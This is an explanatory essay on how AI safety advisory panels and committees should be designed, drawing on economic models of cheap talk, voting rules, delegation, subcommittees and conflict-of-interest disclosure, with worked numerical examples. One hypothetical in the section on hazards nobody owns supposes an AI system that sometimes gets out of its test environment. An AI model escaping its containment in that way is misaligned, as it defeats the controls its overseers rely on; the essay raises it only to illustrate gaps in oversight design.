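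If she is unsure of the informed expert's bias, she has more reason to keep him. Suppose his bias is either 0.05 or 0.30, with equal probability. If she consults both experts, the aligned one is honest, and the informed one is honest if his bias is 0.05. Her loss is then 0.044, compared with 0.047 if she consults only the aligned expert. If the larger possible bias is only 0.12, she should consult the informed expert alone unless she is at least about 70% sure that his bias is 0.05. Above that threshold she should add the aligned expert, though the gain at that point is tiny.

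Greater competence can be a drawback even in a single adviser. *Advice and Competence* (2025) describes a trade-off between more frequent and more informative advice, which sometimes leads a leader to prefer an adviser of limited competence.

Migrow and colleagues illustrate their argument with political appointments. They suggest that after Boris Johnson, as British prime minister, made Dominic Cummings his most senior adviser in 2019, Cummings's presence kept better-informed advisers from speaking honestly. That may be so, but Cummings also dismissed another minister's adviser, and fear of dismissal would silence people even if the model were wrong. These cases show that the pattern is plausible, but they don't test the model.

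On an AI panel, the informed expert is most likely to be someone from a developer who knows the system from the inside. Adding a sympathetic generalist to balance him could make him less candid with the chair. Adding another industry member is worthwhile only if that person has information of his own and the experts' biases stay under the new, lower limit.

### Members who share a source, or hide a bias

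Panel members often rely on the same evaluation. *On the bright side of correlation information transmission* (Battaggion and Karakoç, 2022) extends Austen-Smith's model to two experts who draw on the same test with probability c and on separate tests otherwise. Both can be honest only if neither bias exceeds 1/(4(2 + c)). This limit is 1/8 with separate tests and falls towards 1/12 as c approaches 1, when the second expert adds almost no information. The limit for one expert alone is 1/6. Two industry members who have both read the developer's own report can therefore be worse than one.

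Experts who share a source can't check each other as perfectly informed experts do if there is any chance that their tests were separate. An honest disagreement is then still possible, and she has to respond to it by choosing 1/2.

Battaggion and Karakoç also consider experts whose biases the decision maker doesn't know. Moderate experts report honestly, but radical ones report a problem whatever they find. The decision maker therefore discounts every report of a problem, including those from moderates. This weakens the moderates' reasons for honesty, so their biases must be even smaller for them to report honestly than when biases are known.

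Their most surprising finding is that a shared source can be better for her than separate ones if radicals are common and the overlap is large. If only one expert in four is moderate, moving from fully separate to fully shared tests lowers her loss by only about 0.00006, from roughly 0.076. That gain is too small to justify choosing a panel with shared sources, which do far more harm by making experts less candid.

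### Panels that vote

Many panels vote on a recommendation instead of giving separate reports to the person in charge. In *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, Li, Rosen and Suen (2001) find that members who hold private evidence and have different stakes in a yes-or-no decision don't report their evidence exactly to one another.

Suppose two members must decide whether to restrict a system that is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Each scores his own evidence between 0 and 1, and a score of y multiplies the odds of danger by y/(1 − y). The cautious member thinks a missed danger is twice as bad as a needless restriction, so he would restrict once the odds of danger reach 1 to 2. The industry member thinks a needless restriction is twice as bad as a missed danger, so he would wait until the odds reach 2 to 1.

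The panel members could agree to pool their scores and restrict at even odds. But a cautious member with a score of 0.40 would then report 0.57, doubling the odds to bring the panel's rule in line with his own. The industry member would halve his odds for the same reason. Each would then distort further to offset the other's distortion. As with the lone expert, only coarse reports would remain credible, such as a vote or a grade on a short scale. Li and Suen (2009) explain in *Decision-making in Committees* that members with closer interests can use finer grades.

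The table gives the score at which each member votes to restrict, assuming high scores are proportionally more common among dangerous systems and low scores among safe ones.

| Arrangement | Cautious member | Industry member |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| One vote is enough to restrict | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| One vote is enough, and the industry member needs odds of 4 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
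| Both votes are needed to restrict | 0.11 | 0.62 |

Each member thinks about the cases in which his vote decides the outcome. If one vote is enough to restrict, the cautious member's vote matters only when his colleague votes against restriction, which is some evidence of safety. He therefore needs a higher score to vote for restriction than he would if he decided alone. The industry member also raises his bar, and by much more, because he knows that his colleague votes to restrict on weak evidence. If a more extreme member replaces the industry member, the cautious member lowers his own bar. When the members need odds of 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, stakes alone would put their bars 0.33 apart, and voting widens the gap to 0.51.

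The panel can reach a decision that neither member wants. Suppose the cautious member's score is 0.39 and his colleague's is 0.05. The cautious member votes to restrict, and one vote is enough. But the two scores together imply about a 3% chance of danger, and he would have opposed restriction had he known both. Celik and Severinov find that committees make their worst mistakes when, as here, members see opposite evidence that confirms their biases.

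Even so, members share some information by voting. If each member loses 2 from the mistake that is worse for him and 1 from the other, the cautious member's expected loss is 0.33 when he decides alone on his own evidence and 0.31 on the panel. The industry member's expected loss rises from 0.33 to 0.45, so he would rather decide alone. Li and Suen say that both members prefer the committee if their conflict isn't too large, but in this example it is too large.

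A decision-maker can use the voting rule to protect herself from an extreme new member. If an activist will vote to restrict whatever he sees, she can require both members' votes for a restriction. The panel then decides as the other member would alone, so adding the activist neither helps nor harms her. Li and Suen note that decision-makers of many leanings would accept a panel of two opposed radicals, because each can choose the rule that favours her natural ally, but the panel's advice is of little use.

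### Who should hold a veto?

Panels usually discuss a decision before they vote. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) shows that requiring unanimity can make this discussion less honest. The paper uses a jury, but the example also applies to a panel of three deciding whether to approve a system. Each member has one finding, either reassuring or worrying. Demanding members approve only if all three findings are reassuring, and lenient members approve if at least one is. No member knows whether the others are demanding or lenient.

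If approval needs all three votes and the other two members report honestly, a lenient member with a worrying finding risks nothing by calling it reassuring. The lie changes the decision only when both others have reassuring findings and at least one of them is demanding, and in that case he wants approval. If the others turn out to have worrying findings, he can still vote no.

Under majority rule he no longer has that protection. The lie helps him if both colleagues are demanding and have reassuring findings. But if both are lenient and have worrying findings, his lie persuades them to approve a system that all three would reject if they knew the facts, and he can't outvote them. If each colleague is equally likely to be demanding or lenient, this risk keeps him honest as long as the findings are better than chance. If each colleague has a 60% chance of being demanding, the findings must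 be right at least 74% of the time to keep him honest.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that under unanimity, full honesty is possible only if everyone knows that the members would never disagree given the same evidence. Majority rule can allow full honesty in more cases, but this depends on members not knowing each other's leanings, which is hard to ensure on a panel that publishes its conflicts of interest. If members can prove their findings to one another, unanimity does best instead.

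A veto looks better when the evidence comes from outside. In *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025), a lobbyist who always wants approval designs a public test, and committee members can then investigate further at their own expense. All members want to approve good policies and block bad ones, but they differ in how sure they need to be.

Suppose a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and the developer designs the trial. If he needs to satisfy only members who approve once they are 60% sure a system is safe, his best trial passes every safe system and two thirds of the unsafe ones, because a pass then leaves those members exactly 60% sure. If he must also satisfy a member who needs to be 80% sure, his trial can pass only a quarter of the unsafe systems. All safe systems still pass, so adding the stricter member keeps out more unsafe systems without blocking any safe ones.

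Akkar proves that letting the most demanding member decide alone is at least as good as any other voting rule in every respect. This rule blocks no good policies and lets through the fewest bad ones. Members also don't need to investigate, because the lobbyist supplies just enough evidence to make further checks pointless. By this result, adding an industry member changes nothing if he is easier to satisfy than the strictest member, while adding a stricter campaigner improves the developer's evidence.

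The proof requires that the developer can produce any test for free. Akkar gives a counter-example in which only two tests exist. The 80% member obtains a test that catches four fifths of the bad policies but fails a fifth of the good ones. The 60% member obtains one that passes every good policy but catches only a third of the bad ones, so neither test is better on every count. Akkar also assumes that members settle on the behaviour that suits the lobbyist best. If they instead expect each other to investigate, they may do so after all.

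For AI panels, I would put most weight on who holds the evidence. A veto for a demanding member makes sense when the developer holds it, but the panel should use majority rule when members have their own tests that others can't check.

### How many will do the work?

Members of a large panel are also tempted to leave the work to others. Suppose that members share the decision-maker's aims and report honestly, and that each counts the effort of running a test as equal to a loss of 0.005. By the formula above, the fourth test lowers the loss by 0.0056 and the fifth by 0.0040, so only four members will run a test, whether the panel has five members or fifty. Yet in a panel of ten, a fifth test would lower the members' combined loss by 0.040, eight times the loss that equals the effort of running it.

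Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada conclude in *Appointed Learning for the Common Good* that when gathering information takes effort, a committee must be small to have the best chance of choosing correctly. Li and Suen cite work by Koriyama and Szentes that also finds a best size, but only a small loss from exceeding it. Li and Suen instead recommend that the panel commit to a slightly stricter standard than the evidence warrants. If members are inclined to approve, a higher bar for approval gives each of them more reason to find good evidence. The bar should be higher for larger panels, whose members are more tempted to rely on colleagues.

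A dissenting member can help here too. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that decides at each step whether to vote or to collect more information. More diverse preferences and voting rules closer to unanimity make the committee deliberate longer and decide more accurately. An extra industry or advocacy member may therefore be worth having on a panel that can still order new tests, if the decision can wait for them.

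## When does handing a question to a subcommittee distort the advice?

When members of a large panel leave the work to each other, the usual remedy is to assign each topic to a few of them, who must report on it. How much this helps depends on what the decision-maker can do with the report. She may be free to choose any action after reading it. She may have to either accept it unchanged or reject it and keep the existing rules. Or she may have to carry out whatever the subcommittee decides. Most of this section assumes that the subcommittee knows the state and acts like one expert with a known bias.

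### Advice or a decision

Suppose the subcommittee is the cautious expert from the running example, with a bias of 1/12. If he decides, he sets precaution 1/12 above the right level in every state, and the decision-maker's expected loss is 1/12 squared, or 0.007. If he only advises and she decides, he can credibly report only "low" or "high". Her decision can then be wrong by as much as 1/3, and her expected loss is 0.028, four times as large.

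Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that letting the expert decide beats asking for advice unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the running example, advice with N ranges leaves a loss of 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. If the advice carries any information, N is at least 2, so (N² − 1)/3 is at least 1 and the loss is more than b², the loss when the expert decides.

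The gap is proportionally widest when the bias b is small. As b shrinks, her loss from taking advice falls roughly in line with b/3, while her loss from letting him decide falls with b². At a bias of 0.01, she loses over thirty times as much by taking advice.

Letting him decide is worse for her than deciding without advice once his bias b exceeds about 0.289, where b² = 1/12. His advice becomes worthless at a bias of 0.25, so between 0.25 and 0.289 she should ignore what he says but would still gain by letting him choose.

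She can do better by letting him decide up to a ceiling c. A cautious expert hits the ceiling whenever the state is above c − b. The average of those states is (c − b + 1)/2, and she wants the ceiling to equal that average, so the best ceiling is 1 − b, or 11/12 in the running example. Her loss becomes b² − 4b³/3. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016) note in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation* that in this model such a ceiling does as well as any rule she could commit to.

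| Bias b | He advises | He decides | He decides, up to a ceiling of 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1/12 (0.083) | 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.289 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.051 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

This works only if the regulator keeps her promise to let the delegate decide. When he sets precaution at 0.583, she can work out that the state is 0.50 and will want to overrule him. If he expects that, he is only an adviser again. A statute or a standing rule can prevent her from overruling him. For yes-or-no decisions she may not need one, according to work by Li and Suen that Valsecchi describes. Suppose a regulator leans towards refusing a release and her delegate is even more reluctant. If he refuses, she would have refused anyway, and if he approves,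 his evidence must be strong enough that she is glad to follow him.

Dominguez Martinez and Sloof find that advice can beat full delegation when the expert has incomplete information, when the decision-maker has information of her own, or when she doesn't know his bias. Not knowing his bias can matter a lot. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.3 or −0.3. If he decides, her loss is 0.09, which is worse than with no advice. If he advises, he can say "low" or "high", and she chooses 0.34 or 0.66. He says "high" in states above 0.2 if he wants more precaution and above 0.8 if he wants less. Her loss is then 0.058, although she would ignore him if she knew his bias.

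A decision-maker who doubts that her experts will always agree on the facts does better to let one mildly biased expert decide than to listen to two with opposed biases. With biases of 1/12 and −1/12, letting a single expert decide leaves a loss of 0.007, while the two-expert arrangements that tolerate honest mistakes leave between 0.011 and 0.016. The checking rule leaves only 0.0004, but it does not tolerate such mistakes.

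### A vote without amendments

Legislatures often use the middle arrangement. Under an open rule, members may rewrite what a committee proposes, so the proposal is only advice. Under a closed rule, they must choose between the proposal and the status quo. The US House of Representatives moved towards closed procedures in the nineteenth century. After 1868, a single motion could bring a matter before the House and pass it, and in the late 1870s the House passed major bills this way without debate or amendment. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, asked why a majority that sets its own rules would give up the power to amend.

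In the running example, suppose the existing level of precaution is 1/2 and a closed rule lets the decision-maker only accept or reject the cautious subcommittee's proposal.

- In states below 5/12, it proposes the state plus 1/12, and she accepts because 1/2 would be further from the truth.
- In states from 5/12 to 7/12, she would reject what it wants, and 1/2 stands.
- In states from 7/12 to 3/4, it proposes 5/6. The average of these states is 2/3, exactly halfway between 1/2 and 5/6, so she is just willing to accept.
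- In states above 3/4, it again gets the state plus 1/12.

She can't accept a moderate tightening such as 0.70. If she did, the subcommittee would propose it in states as low as 0.517, and she would usually do better to keep 1/2. Her expected loss is 0.010, far below the 0.028 from advice but above the 0.007 from letting the subcommittee decide. Dessein found more generally that keeping a veto usually hurts the decision-maker unless the conflict is extreme.

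The result also depends on what happens if she rejects the proposal. If the existing level is 11/12, the subcommittee can only propose loosening the rules, which goes against its leaning, and her loss is 0.006. This default has exactly the same effect as the ceiling. Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues (2013), in *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries*, attribute the general result to Mylovanov, who showed that a vote with a well-chosen default is as good as the best rule she could commit to. They doubt that legislatures can often choose the default, but a regulator setting up a licensing system may have more freedom. For a subcommittee that leans towards industry, the best default is the mirror image, 1/12.

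Gilligan and Krehbiel's main argument is about effort. In their model, the committee decides whether to acquire the knowledge, and everyone can see whether it did. Suppose the effort of learning the state is as bad for the subcommittee as a loss of 0.07. If it only advises, learning reduces its expected loss by 0.056, so it doesn't bother, and the decision-maker is left with a loss of 0.083. If its proposal faces a yes-or-no vote with a default of 1/2, learning reduces its loss by 0.087, so it does the work, and the decision-maker's loss falls to 0.010. Gilligan and Krehbiel conclude that the parent body gains from restricting its own power over a wide range of conditions, provided that preferences don't differ too sharply and acquiring the knowledge isn't too burdensome. They add that it can get more work out of a committee by appointing members closer to its own view or by making the research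 less burdensome.

In 1989 Gilligan and Krehbiel extended the argument to a committee of two members with equal and opposite biases. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) later used this design in a laboratory study. Krishna and Morgan corrected the theory for such mixed committees. When members have opposing biases, an open rule or a partly restrictive rule can reveal everything, but a closed rule always wastes some information. The decision-maker may learn the exact state and still be unable to act on it because nobody has proposed the right figure. When members lean the same way, every rule wastes some information, but the closed rule wastes less.

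Ambrus and colleagues note that several authors, starting with Krehbiel in 2001, have doubted whether real committee members would behave as Krishna and Morgan's fully revealing equilibrium requires. That equilibrium, like other fully revealing equilibria, also breaks down when experts make honest mistakes. The lesson for one-sided committees seems more reliable. If the members all lean the same way, but not far, their report should go to a vote without amendments.

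### Who joins the subcommittee

A subcommittee's members learn more because they specialise, but people tend to volunteer for topics in which they have an unusual stake. If the person seeking advice lets the subcommittee decide, her loss grows with the square of its bias. Tripling the bias from 1/12 to 1/4 therefore raises her loss ninefold, from 0.007 to 0.063.

Political scientists disagree about how common such outliers are in Congress. Ambrus and colleagues cite three studies that found many or most committees to be outliers, and work by Krehbiel and by Cox and McCubbins that found no convincing evidence of a systematic pattern. Poole and Rosenthal found that Democratic members became less representative after the early 1950s, mainly on four committees: Agriculture, Armed Services, Veterans' Affairs, and Education and Labor. The first three serve groups with an obvious material interest,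 roughly as self-selection would predict.

If the only people who know the facts have interests far from the decision-maker's, she can give the decision to a body whose interests lie between hers and theirs. Suppose an expert has a bias of 0.3. She gains nothing from his advice and would do worse by letting him decide. But he will be more open with a subcommittee whose bias is 0.15, because it is only 0.15 away from his. He tells it "low" or "high", and it decides. Her loss is 0.15² from the subcommittee's own bias plus 0.043 from the vagueness of what it hears, or 0.066 in total, compared with 0.083 with no advice. If the expert's bias b is below 1/6, she does better to delegate to him directly. Choosing a delegate whose bias is smaller than his by a small amount d reduces her loss by about 2bd but adds d/3 through lost information.

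*Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (Ambrus, Sándor and You, 2012) compares these ideas with votes in the House from 2001 to 2011. It treats each bill's sponsor as the informed party and measures leanings from voting records, using the committee chair's record for the committee and the majority leader's for the House. Closed rules were almost universal when the sponsor's views were close to the leader's and rare when they were far away. When several committees could have handled a bill, the one put in charge was usually the closest to the sponsor, unless the sponsor was extreme. These results fit the theory, but a majority party protecting its own mainstream bills from amendment would produce much the same pattern of closed rules. Ambrus and colleagues accept that other motives are at work, since the data vary widely around the predicted relationship.

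### When someone else passes the report on

A subcommittee often reports to a chair or a parent committee, who then writes the summary that the decision-maker reads. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, studied such chains when everyone has a stake in the decision and there is no direct penalty for sending any particular message. If nobody acts at random, passing a report along never improves it, and the order of the people who pass it along doesn't matter.

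In the running example, a chair can be quite biased without doing any harm. A chair who hears "low" and wants more precaution would change it to "high" only if his ideal were above 5/12, halfway between the decision-maker's responses of 1/6 and 2/3. So he passes the report on faithfully if his bias is at most 1/4 in either direction, and conveys no information if it is larger.

A biased chair distorts precise reports more easily than vague ones. An expert with a bias of 0.01 can use seven ranges when he reports directly to the decision maker, and her loss is 0.003. A chair with a bias of 0.05 would move reports between the narrowest of these ranges, so the expert can use at most five, and her loss is 0.004. If the chair's bias is 0.15, he can use only three, and her loss is nearly 0.010. A biased chair therefore does the most damage to advice from the subcommittees that the decision maker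 has the most reason to trust, and these should report to her directly.

Random behaviour by the committee can reverse this when the expert is very biased. Ambrus and colleagues' article on legislative committees gives the example of an expert with a bias of 0.3 who reports through a committee with a bias of −2/15. The expert says whether the state is above or below 0.133. The committee always passes on "low", but about one time in seven it changes "high" to "low". The decision-maker knows this, so she chooses 0.30 after "low" rather than the 0.067 that an accurate "low" would justify. This makes the expert more willing to admit that the risk is low, and the decision-maker's loss falls from 0.083 to 0.070. A little uncertainty about the committee's exact bias has the same effect, even if the committee does not act randomly.

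This arrangement is the best of those Ambrus and colleagues compare when the expert's bias is between about 0.32 and 1/2. They don't include a ceiling on what the expert may decide, which would reduce the loss to 0.054 in the example with a bias of 0.3.

### Hazards that overlap, and hazards that nobody owns

Dividing the work by subject creates problems that don't appear on a single scale. Suppose a misuse group sets limits on who may use a system, and a loss-of-control group sets how closely its operators must watch it. Each measure protects against its own hazard by the amount it is set at, and by half that amount against the other hazard. If both hazards call for protection of 0.6, setting both measures at 0.4 is enough, since 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If each group ignores the other and sets its measure at 0.6, protection against both hazards is 0.9. The system is then much more restricted than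 anyone wanted, even though neither group exaggerated.

Alonso (2009) studied how a decision-maker should divide control over two activities between herself and an informed expert. If the activities reinforce each other, sharing control always makes the expert's advice more informative. If they can replace each other, sharing control always makes the advice less informative, and one party should control both. Overlapping precautions can replace each other, since a system that few people are allowed to use needs less monitoring.

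In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek studied firms whose divisions each have private information but need to coordinate their decisions. A stronger need to coordinate made the divisions more open with one another and less open with head office. A chair who asks two groups to agree on a joint plan may therefore learn less from them, even though they share more with each other.

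These models take the list of hazards as given, so they leave out the danger that no group is responsible for a hazard. Suppose a misuse group finds that a system is good at discovering security flaws, but decides that this matters little because only skilled people could exploit them. A loss-of-control group finds that the system sometimes gets out of its test environment, but decides that this matters little because the system can do nothing once outside. If the initial chance of serious danger was 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and each finding triples the odds, each group puts the chance at 25%. If both groups report only dangers above 40%, the decision-maker gets two reassuring reports, although the chance given both findings is 50%.

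### When small groups reveal more than a full meeting

Putting all the experts in one room isn't always best, as Wolinsky (1999) found in *Eliciting Information From Multiple Experts*. In his example, the decision-maker faces a yes-or-no choice, and the experts all share the same preferences, which differ a lot from hers. Each expert has one of two possible findings, and can prove only one of the two. She learns nothing useful if the experts never confer, more if all of them confer, and more still if they confer only within separate groups.

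Suppose six experts who lean towards industry each test a system, and each test has an even chance of a worrying result. An expert can prove a worrying result or hide it, but can't prove a clean one. The benefit of restricting the system grows with the number of worrying results. The decision-maker wants to restrict it if she expects more than 3.1 worrying results, but the experts want to only if they expect more than 4.2.

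If the experts don't confer, each reasons that his result matters only when it tips the decision-maker into restricting the system. One result can raise her estimate by at most 1, so in those cases her estimate is below 4.1 and he would rather she didn't restrict. Every expert therefore hides his result, so her estimate is 3.0 and she never restricts.

If all six confer, they show their results only when they have at least five, which happens in 7 of 64 cases. She restricts in those 7 cases.

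Suppose the experts are split into two groups of three that can't talk to each other. Each group shows two worrying results if it has at least two, and otherwise shows nothing. If only one group shows results, she expects 3.0 worrying results in total and doesn't restrict. If both do, she restricts. So a group with exactly two worrying results knows that showing them matters only if the other group also shows two. The other group would then have 2.25 on average, for an expected total of 4.25, so the first group is willing to show its results. She now restricts in 16 cases out of 64. In nine of these the total is four, and the experts would have kept quiet if they had all met.

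| Arrangement | Cases in which she restricts, out of 64 | Average gain over never restricting |
|---|---|---|
| No conferring | 0 | 0 |
| All six confer | 7 | 0.22 |
| Two groups of three | 16 | 0.35 |
| She knows every result | 22 | 0.43 |

Small changes would undo this result. If the experts wanted to restrict only above 4.3, a group with two results would no longer show them. One phone call between the groups would also return her to the result of the full meeting. The result also depends on the experts all leaning the same way and on her knowing it, which is plausible for a panel from a single industry but not for a mixed one. In *Designing Communication Hierarchies*, Migrow (2018) models a manager who designs who reports to whom. Some forces in the model favour bringing people together, while others favour keeping them apart. He found that when experts have different biases, the best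 arrangement puts people with similar biases in the same group.

### A panel with a misuse group and a loss-of-control group

In the example with two overlapping measures, suppose the right level of protection against each hazard is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other. Each group knows the right level only for its own hazard, cares only about that hazard, and wants 1/12 more protection against it than the decision-maker does. Both measures are changes from the current rules, so they can go down as well as up.

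If the groups only advise, each reports its own hazard as "low" or "high". She then works out the two measures that give the protection she wants. Her loss is 0.028 for each hazard, however much the measures overlap.

If each group sets its own measure without knowing the other's choice, it can only allow for what the other does on average. Let h be the protection that one unit of a group's measure gives against the other group's hazard. The loss per hazard is then b² + h²/12. Suppose h is 1/2 and the right levels of protection are 0.6 against misuse and 0.9 against loss of control. The loss-of-control group tightens its measure more than the misuse group expected, and protection against misuse comes out at 0.88 instead of 0.6.

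She can also let each group set the level of *protection* against its own hazard, and have her staff work out the measures that deliver both levels. In the same example, the groups ask for 0.683 and 0.983. The staff set the limits on users at 0.256 and monitoring at 0.856, which gives 0.083 too much protection against each hazard.

| Arrangement | Loss per hazard, h = 1/4 | h = 1/2 | h = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
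| Groups advise | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Each group sets its own measure | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.054 |
| Each group sets the protection level for its hazard | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

With a bias of 1/12, the benefit of letting the groups set their own measures disappears when h reaches 1/2. Letting them set protection levels is better throughout, provided she adopts their figures unchanged and her staff have no stake in the measures.

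If neither group covers a hazard, such as the theft of the system's weights, she can only choose the average level of protection, and her loss is 0.083, twelve times the loss on either of the other hazards. Assigning it to a group with a reputation for bias would still help. Letting a group with a bias of 0.25 set the level would reduce the loss to 0.063, and capping its choice at 0.75 would reduce it to 0.042. The groups also need a joint session to look for dangers that show up only when they combine their findings. If she suspects that members would hold back worrying results, as in Wolinsky's case, she should collect each group's evidence and settle the questions assigned to it before the groups meet.

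## Should a panel's conflicts of interest be made public?

Most of the arrangements described so far work only if the decision-maker knows which way each expert leans. The obvious way to find out is to require experts to declare their interests, but publishing those declarations can make an expert less honest. Experts care how they look to employers, colleagues and the public, and a published conflict changes how people judge them.

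### Looking able and looking unbiased

*Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) studies an expert who only wants to seem well informed. The decision-maker updates her opinion of him by comparing his advice with what turns out to be true. The expert can credibly tell her the direction of his information, but not its strength. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) adds that such an expert typically does not want to report truthfully, even if he knows something about his own accuracy.

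Suppose everyone puts the chance that a system is dangerous at 20%. Half of all experts are able, and their tests give the right answer 90% of the time. The others' tests are no better than a coin toss, and no expert knows which kind he is. An expert whose test shows danger raises his estimate to 37%, so he still thinks the system is probably safe. If the decision-maker expects honest reports, a correct report raises her estimate of the chance that he is able from 50% to 64%, and a wrong one lowers it to 17%. He can expect her estimate to average 34% if he reports danger and 47% if he calls the system safe. If he wants to seem able, he will call it safe, as he would have after a clean test, so she learns nothing from his report.

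The expert would be honest if the general view were weaker than his test, which is right 70% of the time on average. *Reputational cheap talk versus prior information* (Vong, 2025) finds that a decision-maker relies on her prior information alone when it is neither very noisy nor very good.

An expert may also want to look unbiased. Stephen Morris showed in *Political Correctness* (2001) that this can keep even an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants from reporting honestly. Suppose the decision-maker thinks an expert is equally likely to be unbiased or an activist who always warns of danger. The unbiased expert's test is right 80% of the time. If the expert warns her and the danger proves real, she puts the chance that he is unbiased at 44%, because an activist would also have warned her. If he calls the system safe, she is certain that he is unbiased, even if he turns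 out to be wrong. An unbiased expert who hopes she will listen to him next year therefore has a reason to play down a danger he has found. If he cares enough about his reputation, his advice conveys no information.

### Why committees present a united front

*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005; journal version 2007) models two committee members who decide whether to take an unconventional step. They share the same aims but also want to look able. Able members always see the truth and therefore agree with each other, while the others guess. If each member starts with a 50% chance of being able, that chance rises to 60% when the two agree and falls to 33% when they disagree. A public disagreement therefore makes both look less able, so once they have decided, each claims to have supported the decision all along.

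The same motive can distort the decision itself. Suppose the step is worthwhile only if both members' evidence favours it. Taking it then shows that they agreed, which raises each member's reputation for ability to 60%. Not taking it may mean that they disagreed, so it lowers each reputation to 45%. This tempts members who disagree to take the step anyway. If a sure reputation for ability is worth ten times the expected loss from a mistaken step, they take it in about 13% of disagreements. When members cannot misstate their evidence, Visser and Swank recommend requiring unanimity, because the member who cares least about his reputation then decides.

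By one count, only 8% of votes on the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee from 1966 to 1996 were dissents. Publishing the discussion may not help. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007) argue in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* that members of a committee that has to publish transcripts will hold pre-meetings out of public view.

Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested the model with 282 people in a laboratory. When members' earnings depended on how evaluators rated their ability, 71% of their statements to the evaluators were "very confident", against 28% when ratings did not affect their pay. But members paid for their ratings did not distort their decisions more often. The evaluators also learned considerably more about ability when they saw the statements as well as the decisions, although in theory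 the statements should be worthless. So it seems better to ask a committee how confident its members are than to publish only its conclusion.

### When a hidden conflict helps

Keeping an expert's bias secret can be useful even if nobody cares about reputation. Li and Madarász showed in 2008 that if the decision-maker doesn't know which way an expert leans, and the expert's bias isn't too large, both do better when the bias stays secret.

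Suppose an expert's bias is equally likely to be 1/12 or −1/12. He names the action he wants, anywhere between 1/12 and 11/12, and the decision-maker adopts it, so he has no reason to misreport. When he says 0.50, either he is cautious and the state is 0.417, or he leans towards industry and the state is 0.583. The two cases are equally likely, so 0.50 is her best action. Her expected loss is 0.006, the same as if she had let him decide up to the best ceiling. If she knew his bias, he could again say only "low" or "high", and her loss would rise to 0.028.

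This depends on the two directions being about equally likely, which they would not be if she drew all her experts from one industry. Secrecy also prevents her from checking one expert against another, although the two-expert arrangements that tolerate honest mistakes leave her with a loss above 0.006.

*Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (Li and Liu, 2022) finds a similar effect when an expert's evidence is verifiable but he may not have any. Suppose he has proof of the state nine times in ten. If he is silent and the decision-maker doesn't know which way he leans, she chooses 1/2. If she knows he leans towards precaution, she suspects him of hiding reassuring evidence and chooses 0.375. That is a mistake when he has no evidence, and knowing his bias raises her expected loss from 0.010 to 0.011. Disclosure would help in this example only if he were almost certain to have evidence.

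In experiments, disclosure has made advice worse, better or no different. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosure neither hurt nor helped. Chung and Harbaugh (2019) found that uncertainty about an adviser's bias made biased advisers lie more and led unbiased advisers to recommend the opposite of what a biased one would, much as Morris predicted. These results suggest that a decision-maker who reads a declaration of interests should also have a fixed way of adjusting for those interests.

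### Publishing only the count

Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, ask what an auditor with an accurate register of conflicts should publish. In their model, each member of a panel says whether a system is dangerous or safe. Each has run a test, and each has an interest that favours one answer, with either answer equally likely. An expert who reports against his interest suffers a private penalty, perhaps a difficult conversation with his employer, and the size of this penalty varies between experts.

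Before anyone reports, the auditor commits to publishing each expert's interest, only how many experts lean each way, or nothing about their interests. The experts then file named, sealed reports at the same time, without conferring, and the auditor publishes whatever it committed to. Later the public learns the truth and revises its opinion of each expert's ability. Experts care only about that opinion and what they lose by reporting against their interest.

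Making an expert's conflict of interest public gives him an excuse, though it might also shame him into honesty. Suppose half the experts are skilled, with tests that are right 75% of the time, and the other half have tests that are right 55% of the time. An expert from industry finds a danger, and only one in ten experts in his position would report it. The table shows how likely the public will think it is that he is skilled, starting from 50%.

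| What he does | Conflict named | Conflict secret |
|---|---|---|
| Warns, and is right | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| Warns, and is wrong | 35.7% | 49.0% |
| Says "safe", and is right | 50.5% | 51.0% |
| Says "safe", and is wrong | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| Average if he warns | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| Average if he says "safe" | 49.8% | 49.7% |

If the public knows that an expert works in industry, it assumes he would have said "safe" whatever he found, so it hardly blames him if that turns out to be wrong. It also knows that a warning from him must reflect his own test. His reputation gains a lot if the warning is right and loses even more if it is wrong, and the expected gain and loss cancel out because he doesn't know whether he is competent. If his conflict is secret, he can expect to gain a little reputation by warning and lose a little by saying "safe". Honesty improves his expected reputation by 0.6 points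 when his conflict is secret and by less than 0.2 points when it is public.

When hardly any experts report against their interests, naming conflicts cuts the reputational reward for doing so to exactly a quarter of its level under secrecy. In a very large panel, publishing only the number of conflicts makes the reward a quarter larger than under secrecy. Lukyanov and Salakhov's ratio of 1:4:5, for naming, secrecy and publishing the number, doesn't depend on how able the experts are or how good their tests are.

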